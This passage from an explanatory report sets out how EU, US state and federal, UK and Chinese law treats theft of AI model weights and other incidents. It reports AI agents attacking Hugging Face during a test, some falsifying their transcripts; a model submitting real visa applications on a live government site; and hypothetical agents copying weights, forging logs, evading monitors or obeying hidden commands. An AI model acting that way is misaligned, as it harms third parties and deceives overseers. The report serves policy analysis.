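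One argument that a quiet theft falls outside the definition is that the words "leads to" suggest harm must already have occurred. The definition also refers to an AI system, and weights in storage may not belong to any system in use. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. The Code is voluntary, and its drafters had no power to extend the law.

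A theft that has caused no known harm is arguably still reportable under the Code. The Code sets deadlines of ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to property, so a separate five-day deadline for a breach suggests that the drafters considered a breach reportable in itself. Under the Code, readers should also interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a copy of a dangerous model in unknown hands is an obvious example of that risk.

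A theft of model weights might also count as serious harm to property, because the developer loses much of the advantage of being the only company that has them. But the developer still has the original, and legal systems differ over whether information is property.

The narrower reading seems closer to the wording of the Act. The five-day deadline would still have an effect under that reading, because a developer would have to report sooner if the thief used the weights to cause one of the listed harms. But a company that signed the Code agreed to Measure 9.3 as well as to the Act. If it did not report stolen weights, it would be relying on a technical argument that the AI Office might reject, to avoid a fairly short report. Most signatories would be wise to report the theft. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

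### One theft under all four regimes

Suppose a developer has signed the Code and falls under all three state laws. On Wednesday 6 January 2027, it discovers that somebody used an engineer's credentials three days earlier to copy the weights of its newest model to an outside server. It does not know who did this or where the copy is now, and it knows of no injury.

If the developer follows the Code, it sends an initial report by Monday 11 January. It gives the date of the transfer, names the model, describes the logs, and says that it has replaced the credentials and suspended access to the weights. It might recommend that the authorities ask cloud companies to look for the copy. It reports no known harm so far beyond the loss of the file, and lists the thief's identity and the location of the copy as unknown. If the incident is still unresolved, the next report is due by 8 February.

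The developer can resolve the incident without catching anyone. The Code requires corrective measures that repair the harm, if possible, and that assess and reduce the systemic risk. A developer might do this by closing the route the thief used, strengthening the safeguards on the version it still sells, and assessing what somebody could do with the copy. After resolving the incident, it has 60 days to send a final report.

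California's law does not reach the theft. The copying was certainly exfiltration, but it is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The definition has three other categories, and none of them fits the known facts:

- Harm from a catastrophic risk. This means a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways, such as helping to create a biological weapon. A fall in the developer's share price does not count as property damage.
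- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to produce it does not count.

New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines but use the same definition, so the developer does not have to report the theft there either.

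The 24-hour rule has a related gap. California requires disclosure within 24 hours only if a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If the developer learned that the thieves planned to use the model in an attack the next day, the rule, read literally, would not apply, because the theft would not be a critical safety incident until someone was injured. Any sensible developer would call the police anyway, but the AI law would not require it to.

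Suppose that in March a gang uses an AI model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The theft may now be reportable in all three states if the death resulted from it. To find out, the developer has to determine whether the gang used the stolen copy, perhaps by testing the gang's model for a planted fingerprint. It may therefore have to identify the gang, or at least its model, before it knows whether it has anything to report. In New York, it must report within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, so a developer there can more easily argue that it was still investigating.

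The state laws don't require a developer to name the culprit, but the kind of culprit may also determine whether the developer has to report at all, even when nobody has been injured. If investigators found that one of the developer's own AI agents had copied the weights and falsified logs to hide it, the category for deceptive models might apply. If it did, the developer would have to tell the state about a theft that it could have kept private if an outside intruder had been responsible.

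A developer can still report voluntarily. California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from members of the public, so a researcher who found the weights online could report this to the state even if the developer had no duty to do so.

### How the regimes treated the Hugging Face case

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested these rules, though an OpenAI model was the attacker rather than the stolen property. Arnold and Llerena considered the case that month, soon after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report. Nobody had been physically injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the category for deceptive models could still have applied.

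The agents carried out their attack during a test of their hacking ability, but OpenAI had not designed the test to make them deceive it or attack a real company, so this part of the definition was arguably met. Arnold and Llerena were less sure about deception, because it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside review published in August found that some agents had falsified their transcripts, which at least partly answered that question.

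The hardest requirement to meet was that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought an attack with no injuries and limited costs fell far short of an event that could kill dozens of people. Others might think an unplanned attack by hundreds of agents was the kind of warning the law should cover. California officials said in September that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

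OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI. The Code lists cyberattacks alongside the exfiltration of weights, so the five-day deadline would cover an attack like this one if it counted as a serious breach. OpenAI judged on 20 July that its agents were probably involved. If the five days began then, they ended on 25 July. GovAI does not give the date of the notification, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

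A developer whose model weights are stolen can start the EU process without knowing who took them, because it knows that its own model is involved. But if a model attacks another organization, its developer has no reason to report until it suspects that its model was the attacker. In this case, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the attacker's identification, and the EU reporting deadline had probably not begun for anyone during that time.

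Even after a report, the EU does not require an independent outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI considers both serious gaps.

### The federal position since October 2026

The US federal government has demanded that AI companies report incidents immediately, but it has not announced penalties for those that don't. On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that its other leaders included the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A few days earlier, leading AI companies had signed a White House safety accord, which Trump called "morally binding" but which has no legal force.

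The task force's demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was meant to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice version failed to load. The State Department said it had processed none of the applications and that its systems had not been compromised.

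On 9 October, the task force told Axios that disclosing and remedying such incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force's statement did not specify how the government would enforce this or punish companies that did not comply. The government would normally need a statute, or a regulation based on one, to fine a company for not reporting. Still, a company that wants federal contracts or fears new legislation has good reason to take the demand seriously.

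The task force then asked Michael to design a formal process for companies to alert federal officials to breaches, hacks and other incidents, at the same meeting where it adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also again told companies to report (Stan, 16 October 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, which makes them due in the first half of February 2027. The exact date depends on whether the period began with the task force's creation or its first meeting.

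Officials have given different impressions of how binding the process will be. Yeni Safak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which Clayton's office emphasised voluntary standards. On 17 October, Clayton said the government wanted to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reported that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. If it was still considering this, its statement of 9 October is unlikely to have settled whether reporting would be mandatory.

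In early November, Michael said the task force would publish, within a week or two, a list of the laws that already apply to AI companies. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quoted his warning that without a clear framework, members of Congress might write rules that "could kill the industry". Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* claims that the task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Emergent sells software, so its page is weak evidence of government policy.

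According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies have promised to set up internal oversight teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. An auditor might discover a theft that a company had kept quiet, but the promise to hire one does not by itself create a duty to report it to the government.

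Companies could eventually meet some state reporting requirements by following federal rules instead. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for SB 53's reporting rules if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent. New York's law also allows federal substitutes for some reports. This might reduce companies' paperwork a lot, but it would not give the states information about quiet thefts unless the federal rules covered them.

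### When the label depends on the culprit

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant action that breaches its operator's controls and that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. It can be hard to apply while the source is unknown.

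The agencies contrast this with a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. An AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, and weights copied by an unknown party could fall under either definition or both:

| Who copied the weights | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder with a stolen password | No | Yes |
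| An AI agent acting without instruction | Yes, if it got around the operator's controls | Yes |
| An AI agent obeying an outsider's hidden command | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes |
| An employee who had no permission to copy them | No | Yes |

The last column is the same in every row because US law defines a cybersecurity incident by its effect on information and systems, or by a violation of law or security policy, whoever is responsible. The developer can therefore treat the theft as a cybersecurity incident on the first day and, when it knows more, decide whether to call it a control incident.

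Cybersecurity incidents and control incidents call for different reports. According to National Law Review, the agencies want developers to meet their legal obligations first, including any duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA or the police. They then want developers to voluntarily share information about control incidents with the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. A developer cannot explain this if it doesn't know whether an agent was involved.

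Developers could partly address the problem by reporting near-misses. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If investigators cannot tell who took the weights, but find that an agent had been able to open them and send them out unmonitored, the developer could report this as at least a near-miss and say that it does not know whether an agent took them.

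It makes sense to separate the two kinds of incident because they may need different fixes. A company whose agent ignored its limits may need to change how it trains or supervises the agent, while a company whose agent obeyed an intruder may need to keep untrusted text away from it. But TechRadar's opinion article calls the exclusion of hijacked agents a blind spot. Whether anybody told the agent to attack makes little difference at first to the organisation it attacked.

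The task force has a wider scope than the guidance. Its review includes breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, so Michael's process could cover a theft regardless of who was responsible. But NIST may keep the distinction elsewhere. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering splitting its main incident response guide into a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If it does, a developer with an unexplained theft would have to start with both parts.

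### Whether developers should report thefts that have caused no harm

Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should hear about model theft even if it has not yet harmed anyone. If companies report only events that cause deaths or enormous damage, governments will mostly learn what they already know from the news. Arnold and Llerena also object that existing laws make a developer settle difficult questions before it has to report, such as whether an incident demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. Officials may need the report to answer those questions.

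Their argument is particularly strong when the thief is unknown. Intelligence agencies may be able to find out who has the weights, but only if someone tells them about the theft. Since a state would probably use the weights quietly, harm might appear only months later, or in a form that nobody connects with the theft. A rule that requires a report only after an injury is therefore least effective against the most capable thieves.

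GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, company disclosures, victims and government evaluators, even though several places already have reporting laws. These sources are even less likely to reveal a stolen copy of a model that leaves no public trace. Ziosi (2026) also argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

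California lawmakers made several changes to SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, including limiting certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. Anthropic supported it.

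A harm threshold is useful because an injury is usually easier to establish than an abstract increase in risk, and because the threshold keeps minor events out of the reporting system. If a state required a report of every unauthorised access to weights, a developer might have to report an engineer who briefly opened the wrong folder. Officials could receive hundreds of such reports and overlook the one that described a theft.

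Reporting also takes time when a company has little to spare. In the first three days after a theft, the people who best understand the storage logs may also be the ones trying to shut the intruder out. Arnold and Llerena accept that rapid reporting could interfere with this work. They suggest a simple notice at first, then a fuller report after the company has dealt with the incident or when officials ask for one.

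If a report on how somebody stole a model's weights leaks, it could help the next thief, particularly if the developer has not yet fixed the weakness. Hoefer adds that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor may learn from a candid report exactly what failed and what the company knew at the time. A company that fears this may write as little as possible or have its lawyers closely supervise the drafting. It might even avoid investigating thoroughly so that it has less to report.

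Lawmakers can reduce these problems before anyone is injured. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The protection should cover the report but not any negligence it describes, or a company could escape responsibility for poor security by admitting to it.

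The better rule would require a short, confidential notice whenever a developer reasonably believes that somebody has copied the weights of one of its most capable models without permission. It would not cover minor access mistakes, such as an engineer opening the wrong folder. The notice would state which model was involved, when the copying probably took place, how the developer knows, and what it has not established. A developer could write the notice in an hour, and would have to collect the same facts for its own investigation.

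## Reporting duties under cybersecurity, privacy and securities law

A developer that doesn't have to report a leak or theft under the AI laws may still have to report it under older, more general laws. Privacy law applies if the thief took information about people, cybersecurity law if the developer provides certain digital services, and securities law if its shares are publicly traded. A company can report under any of these laws without knowing who was responsible, though some require it to pass on whatever it suspects.

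The table is current as of early December 2026. The US CIRCIA rule and the UK Bill are not yet in force, so their rows describe proposals.

| Regime | Status | What starts the deadline | First deadline | Cause or culprit | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law (GDPR, Article 33) | In force | Awareness that a breach has compromised personal data | 72 hours | Nature of the breach; no culprit | Further details in phases |
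| EU cybersecurity law (NIS2, Article 23) | In force through national laws | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Any suspicion of a malicious act; later, the likely root cause | Update at 72 hours, then a final report within a month |
| US critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) | Final rule under White House review | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | Details of anyone the company reasonably believes responsible | Supplemental reports |
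| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament | Awareness of a qualifying incident | 24 hours | Nature of the incident, as far as known | Fuller report at 72 hours |
| China's incident-reporting measures | In force since November 2025 | An incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | First analysis of the cause, and clues to the attacker | Missing details promptly; a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident |
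| US securities law (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | In force | The company's decision that the incident is material | 4 business days | Nature, scope and timing; no culprit | Amended form within 4 business days of learning missing facts |

### When a company becomes aware of a breach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies established in the EU and to others that offer services to people there, so it covers most large AI developers. A company must notify a privacy regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The UK has its own version with the same deadline.

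The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers a company aware of a breach when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company may first investigate briefly. For example, if a stranger emails a developer claiming to have its payroll file, the claim alone does not start the 72-hour period. If staff then check the logs and find that an unknown address downloaded the file, the period starts at that point, even if they don't know who used the address.

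The company may not need to know that anybody has read the data. In one of the board's examples, a company loses a USB stick holding unencrypted personal data. It often cannot tell whether a stranger has opened the files, but it becomes aware of the breach when it realises the stick is missing.

A company can have more reason to report a breach when the source is unknown. If an employee sends staff records to the wrong supplier, the company may trust that supplier to delete them and conclude that the risk is low. It can't place that trust in a recipient it hasn't identified, and under the board's guidelines, unknown or possibly malicious intentions can raise the level of risk.

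The first notification should describe the kinds of records involved, roughly how many people they concern, the likely consequences and the company's response. A company that misses the deadline has to give reasons. If a company later finds that no breach occurred, it can tell the regulator, and the board says there is no penalty for having reported. Reporting early is therefore sensible when the evidence is incomplete.

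In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU agreed its position on the wider package, the Digital Omnibus, on 21 October 2026. The Council wants companies to file cybersecurity and data reports through one entry point in each member state, instead of the EU-wide portal the Commission proposed. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position.

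### Why stolen weights may fall outside privacy law

Breach-notification laws are meant to protect the people whose information a company holds, and generally do not cover the company's own secrets. If a thief copies a training method worth billions of dollars but takes no personal information, the company may have no duty to report the theft to a privacy regulator.

US state laws are particularly narrow. California's covers listed kinds of information, such as a name together with an unencrypted Social Security number. Since January 2026, a company has had 30 days from discovering a breach of this information to notify affected Californians, though it may take longer if police request a delay or if it needs the time to establish the scope of the breach. A research memo that lists its authors' names and work email addresses would normally fall outside this law. Those names are personal data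 under the GDPR, but the developer might reasonably judge the risk to the authors too low to require a report.

Research files can contain sensitive material that isn't apparent from their titles. A folder of agents' transcripts may include customers' questions, and a safety test may use real conversations. Someone needs to search the files for personal data before the developer concludes that it lost only technical information.

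Whether the weights themselves contain personal data is harder to settle. A model can memorise and repeat parts of its training data, including people's names and phone numbers. In 2024 Hamburg's privacy regulator argued that a large language model does not store personal data, because it holds only fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them. Later that year the European Data Protection Board was more cautious, saying that regulators must consider each model separately and that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

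On the board's view, a developer whose unreleased model was stolen may have to test its own copy before it can decide whether to notify. If ordinary prompts produce real people's private phone numbers, the theft probably exposed personal data. The developer cannot rely on filters that block such answers in its own service, because the thief's copy may run without them.

### Trade secrets and malicious acts under NIS2

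NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, mainly covers medium and large companies in listed sectors. The list includes cloud computing and data centres but not AI development. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet could count as a cloud provider, depending on how it runs the service. Each member state must write the directive into its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline.

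A 2024 EU regulation, which covers cloud providers and several other kinds of digital company, treats an incident as significant if it has caused or could cause the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Unreleased weights would normally count as trade secrets. A company could therefore have to report a theft of weights in Europe within 24 hours, even if the theft falls outside the state AI laws because it injured nobody.

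The regulation's introduction defines awareness much as the privacy regulators do, as reasonable certainty after an initial assessment. In its early warning, the company must say, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act caused the incident. A developer would have good reason to suspect such an act in the earlier example of the night-time transfer. If the weights had been in a folder open to anyone with the link, the developer could say it had not ruled out an accident.

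After 72 hours the company must update this assessment and share any available indicators of compromise. The final report covers the threat or root cause that likely triggered the incident, so the company can give its best explanation without proving it. If the incident is ongoing after a month, the company sends a progress report then and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

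### The unfinished CIRCIA rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became US law in 2022, but companies do not have to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still open on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

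CISA's 2024 proposal would probably cover the largest AI developers. It would apply to organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology, if they exceed the government's size limits for a small business, and to some smaller organisations because of what they do. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 316,000 organisations. Industry and Congress objected that the proposal was too broad, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* says it is unclear how CISA will change the definition of a covered organisation in response. Developers can't be certain that they are covered until CISA publishes the final text.

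The proposed deadline begins when a company "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred. A covered incident must be substantial, such as a major loss of confidentiality. Theft of a leading model's weights would very likely qualify.

Unlike the GDPR, the Act requires a report to include, where applicable, any identifying or contact details for each actor that the company reasonably believes was responsible. "Where applicable" means that a company with no reasonable belief about the culprit has nothing to enter. A vague suspicion of a rival country would not be enough. An email address from a ransom demand would be worth including even if the name attached to it were false.

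Companies would also have to send supplemental reports as they learn more and keep related records for two years. CISA could issue subpoenas to companies that failed to report.

In the meantime, private companies can report to CISA voluntarily. The form, which CISA updated on 9 November, includes questions about malware, hacking techniques, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and insider threats. CISA compares the answers to find links between incidents that look unrelated. A developer that can't identify an intruder from its own evidence may therefore learn who it was through evidence from another victim. Some developers must already report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours because they hold defence contracts.

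### How far the UK Bill reaches AI developers

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update cybersecurity rules from 2018. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November, and that the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December.

Several parts of the Bill could apply to an AI developer. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) explains that the Bill covers cloud services and British data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the centre only for itself. Regulators could also designate important suppliers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that designation could bring a developer under the Bill if an energy company or data centre uses its model. Peers were unsure whether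 generative AI counted as a digital service under the Bill, so they proposed an amendment, published by UK Parliament, to find out.

Miller writes in *Cyber security* that a late addition to the Bill would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. As with the US guidance on control incidents, a developer may not know at first whether the clause applies to a theft.

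The ordinary reporting duty depends much less on the source. It would cover serious security compromises that have not disrupted any service, so a company could not leave a theft unreported just because its systems kept working. The Bill's definition of an incident includes events merely capable of causing harm, though tests of likelihood apply to notification, according to UK Parliament's explanatory note to a Lords amendment.

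In February, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that companies also report whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system. That would help officials recognise the first case of an unfamiliar problem, but a company might not know within three days. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, warned that a duty to report AI incidents might apply only to the victims that run essential services and not to the AI companies. A developer that is itself the victim would then have to report only if its own service is covered.

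A developer could also have to report to the UK authorities if the thief tries to extort money from it. On 3 December 2026 the government announced plans to make medium and large businesses report ransomware attacks, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). A separate ban on payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure would also cover extortion that uses stolen data without locking any computers. It isn't clear whether the reporting duty would cover this kind of extortion, which is the more likely kind if someone has copied a model's weights.

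### Clues to the attacker in China

China has the most explicit requirement about the attacker, in its Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The measures cover companies that run networks in mainland China or provide services through them, including developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. They would not normally cover a US developer with no Chinese operations.

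The report must cover the time, type and effects of the incident, a first analysis of its cause, and leads for further investigation. Those leads include possible information about the attacker, the route of the attack and the weaknesses that made it possible. A company that can't establish the cause or the likely consequences in time may report the basic facts first and add the rest later. In its final review, the company must also explain how it dealt with those responsible, who could include its own negligent staff as well as an intruder.

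Not every theft would be serious enough. An incident counts as "relatively major" if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Stolen weights may be worth far more than that, but the developer still has its own copy, so it could argue that a quiet theft had not yet caused a direct loss. An incident also gets this grade if the theft of "important data" threatens national security. The developer would find it harder to dispute the grade if the weights met that description.

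### Materiality and Form 8-K

Public companies file Form 8-K with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to give notice of important events. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the form has required domestic companies to disclose any cybersecurity incident they determine to be material. Because securities law protects investors, materiality depends on whether investors would care about the incident. The disclosure duty applies to Alphabet and Meta, for example, but not to private AI companies.

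A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how probable the event is and how much it would matter. Suppose a developer with annual sales of $20 billion thinks there is a 10% chance that a thief will publish its newest model, which would cost it $4 billion in sales. Although the expected loss is only 2% of sales ($400 million), many investors would want to know about a 10% chance of losing a fifth of the company's sales. No fixed percentage determines whether a fact is material, and companies must also consider harm that is harder to measure, such as damage to their reputation or competitive position.

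The four business days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be later than when it discovers the incident. The company cannot put off the decision to gain time, because it must decide "without unreasonable delay after discovery". When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that a company may know enough to judge materiality before it has complete information, particularly if the incident affects its "crown jewels". For an AI developer, unreleased weights are an obvious example.

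Not knowing who the attacker is does not by itself postpone a company's duty to disclose. Item 1.05 requires a company to describe the nature, scope and timing of an incident and its material effects, but not to identify the attacker. The SEC has also said that an accident can qualify, so a company does not have to decide first whether anyone acted maliciously. The attacker's identity may affect the estimate of harm, but the company can weigh the possibilities without settling on one.

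The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made such a disclosure in May 2025. It reported that an unknown person had emailed on 11 May, claiming to have customer information and internal documents and demanding money. Coinbase believed this person had paid overseas contractors or employees to collect the material. It was able to file within four business days without naming the person, and it gave a preliminary cost estimate of $180 million to $400 million.

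If a company lacks some of the required information when it files, it must say so and amend the form later. Microsoft reported in January 2024 that a state-backed group had read some employees' emails. In March, Microsoft amended the filing to disclose that the group had used what it found to get into some of the company's source code repositories.

A company can delay disclosure for national security reasons only if the US attorney general tells the SEC in writing that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The attorney general can extend it by up to another 30 days and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by up to a further 60 days. Companies normally send the request through the FBI, which expects to receive it as soon as they decide the incident is material.

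The Justice Department's guidelines focus on the danger from publicizing an incident, rather than the danger from the incident itself. That a foreign state may have stolen a powerful model is therefore not enough to justify delaying disclosure. A company would have a stronger case if investigators were still watching an intruder who would disappear after reading the announcement, even if they didn't yet know who the intruder was.

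### What Anthropic told investors about theft

Before a company sells shares to the public in the US, it describes its business and risks in a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and filed publicly in October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the company's warning that hackers could access its models, other intellectual property and users' personal data. Anthropic named states, state-sponsored groups and insiders as possible threats. It said someone might get a job there under a false identity, and outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data.

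These warnings cover several possible sources of a theft, but they describe what could happen and are not evidence of whether anyone has stolen Anthropic's weights. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* describes past intrusions, but in those, four of Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems.

A company takes a legal risk if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million, partly because it had called cyber risks hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data. On the same day the SEC fined Mimecast, an email security company, $990,000 for playing down an attack, in part by not disclosing what kind of code the hackers had stolen. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

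A company does not have to file Form 8-K reports until its registration takes effect. If it discovered a material theft before then, it would have to correct the registration statement before using it to sell shares. Once the registration took effect, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K would apply to new incidents.

### A theft of staff records and weights

Suppose a publicly traded US developer has an office in Dublin and counts as a cloud provider under NIS2. Assume the CIRCIA rule has taken effect as CISA proposed it. In June 2027, an unknown party copies staff records and the weights of an unreleased model. The Dublin office learns each fact at the same time as headquarters, and all times are Irish.

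| Date | What the developer knows or decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 June, 9 a.m. | A server has sent a large amount of data to an unfamiliar address | Staff investigate; no deadline has clearly begun |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | The data included 9,000 staff records, with Social Security numbers and Irish employees' bank details | The GDPR's 72 hours begin, and the developer counts CIRCIA's from now to be safe |
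| Tuesday 8 June, 10 a.m. | The same intruder also copied the weights | NIS2's 24 hours begin |
| Wednesday 9 June, 10 a.m. | The route is still unclear | NIS2 early warning due, stating that the developer suspects a malicious act |
| Wednesday, 4 p.m. | Executives decide that the theft is material | Four business days begin; any request for a national security delay should go to the FBI now |
| Thursday 10 June, 3 p.m. | The culprit is unknown | GDPR notification and CIRCIA report due |
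| Friday 11 June, 10 a.m. | The investigation continues | Fuller NIS2 notification due |
| Tuesday 15 June | The culprit is still unknown | Form 8-K due |
| Wednesday 7 July | The developer has identified the affected employees | Notices to Californian employees due |
| About 11 July | Investigators have a likely explanation | Final NIS2 report due if the incident is over |

The staff records start the GDPR notification deadline on Monday, whatever happened to the weights. It would be a mistake for the developer to wait until Tuesday to start counting that deadline because the weights are worth far more. The GDPR notification doesn't need to mention the weights unless they contain personal data. The EU's AI rules require separate reports with their own deadlines.

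The reports should be consistent, and each could include the same sentence: "Someone copied these files, and we have not established who." The Form 8-K will be public, so the developer can leave out technical details that would help the intruder or hinder the developer's own response.

On 21 June, investigators discover that the intruder took 9,400 staff records and got in through a supplier's account. The developer sends the new number to the privacy regulator, files a supplemental report with CISA, and explains in its final NIS2 report how the intruder got in. It probably need not amend its Form 8-K, because 400 more records would hardly change an investor's view of the model's theft. If the form had said that the developer could not yet estimate the financial effect, and a major customer then cancelled its contract because of the theft, the developer would have to file an amendment within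 four business days of determining that effect.

In September, police arrest a former employee of the supplier. The arrest does not restart any of the original deadlines. If the developer reasonably believes the suspect is responsible and has not yet told CISA that the incident is over, it should send the suspect's details in another supplemental report.

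## Telling affected parties, other developers and the public

Officials may keep a developer's reports confidential, so a developer can meet every legal reporting deadline and still leave most people uninformed. The developer also has to decide what to tell the people a leak or theft could harm, the other AI developers the same intruder might attack next, and the public, usually before it knows who was responsible.

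### What each audience needs

Victims need to know how to protect themselves. If somebody copied a file containing a customer's API key, the developer can tell the customer when it happened, which key to replace and which network addresses to look for in the customer's logs, even without knowing who the thief is. Developers rarely have a good reason to delay such a notice, and the customer's logs may expire if they do.

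Some victims are easy to overlook. AI developers test their models by having them search for flaws in other companies' software. If a thief copies a report listing unfixed flaws, the software's makers are victims too, even though the thief has never accessed their systems.

Occasionally a suspicion about the source changes what a victim should do. Suppose the leaked files include the home address of a researcher who fled an authoritarian country. She needs to know that the thief might work for that country's government, even if the developer puts the chance at only 10%. The developer can warn her privately without accusing anyone in public. Apple similarly warns users that mercenary spyware may have targeted their phones, without naming an attacker or a country.

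Other developers need technical indicators, such as the intruder's network addresses, the hashes of any programs it used, and the way it registered fraudulent accounts, so that they can search their own records for them. A match might help identify the intruder.

The public needs to know what someone could do with the leaked or stolen material, whether the developer's services are still safe to use, and what the developer has done about the problem. Most people have no use for a list of network addresses. The phrase "security incident" is too vague, because it could mean that someone saw a marketing plan or that a criminal gang has a model that can hack into banks.

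Developers should tell victims about a theft before they tell the public. If victims first learn about it from a newspaper, the thief can read the same article and use a stolen key before its owner replaces it.

### Writing the first statement

In a sound first statement, the developer sets out what it has established, what it suspects and how firmly, what it does not know, and when it will publish an update. Suppose a developer discovers that somebody has copied some of its internal test reports. On 11 March it might write:

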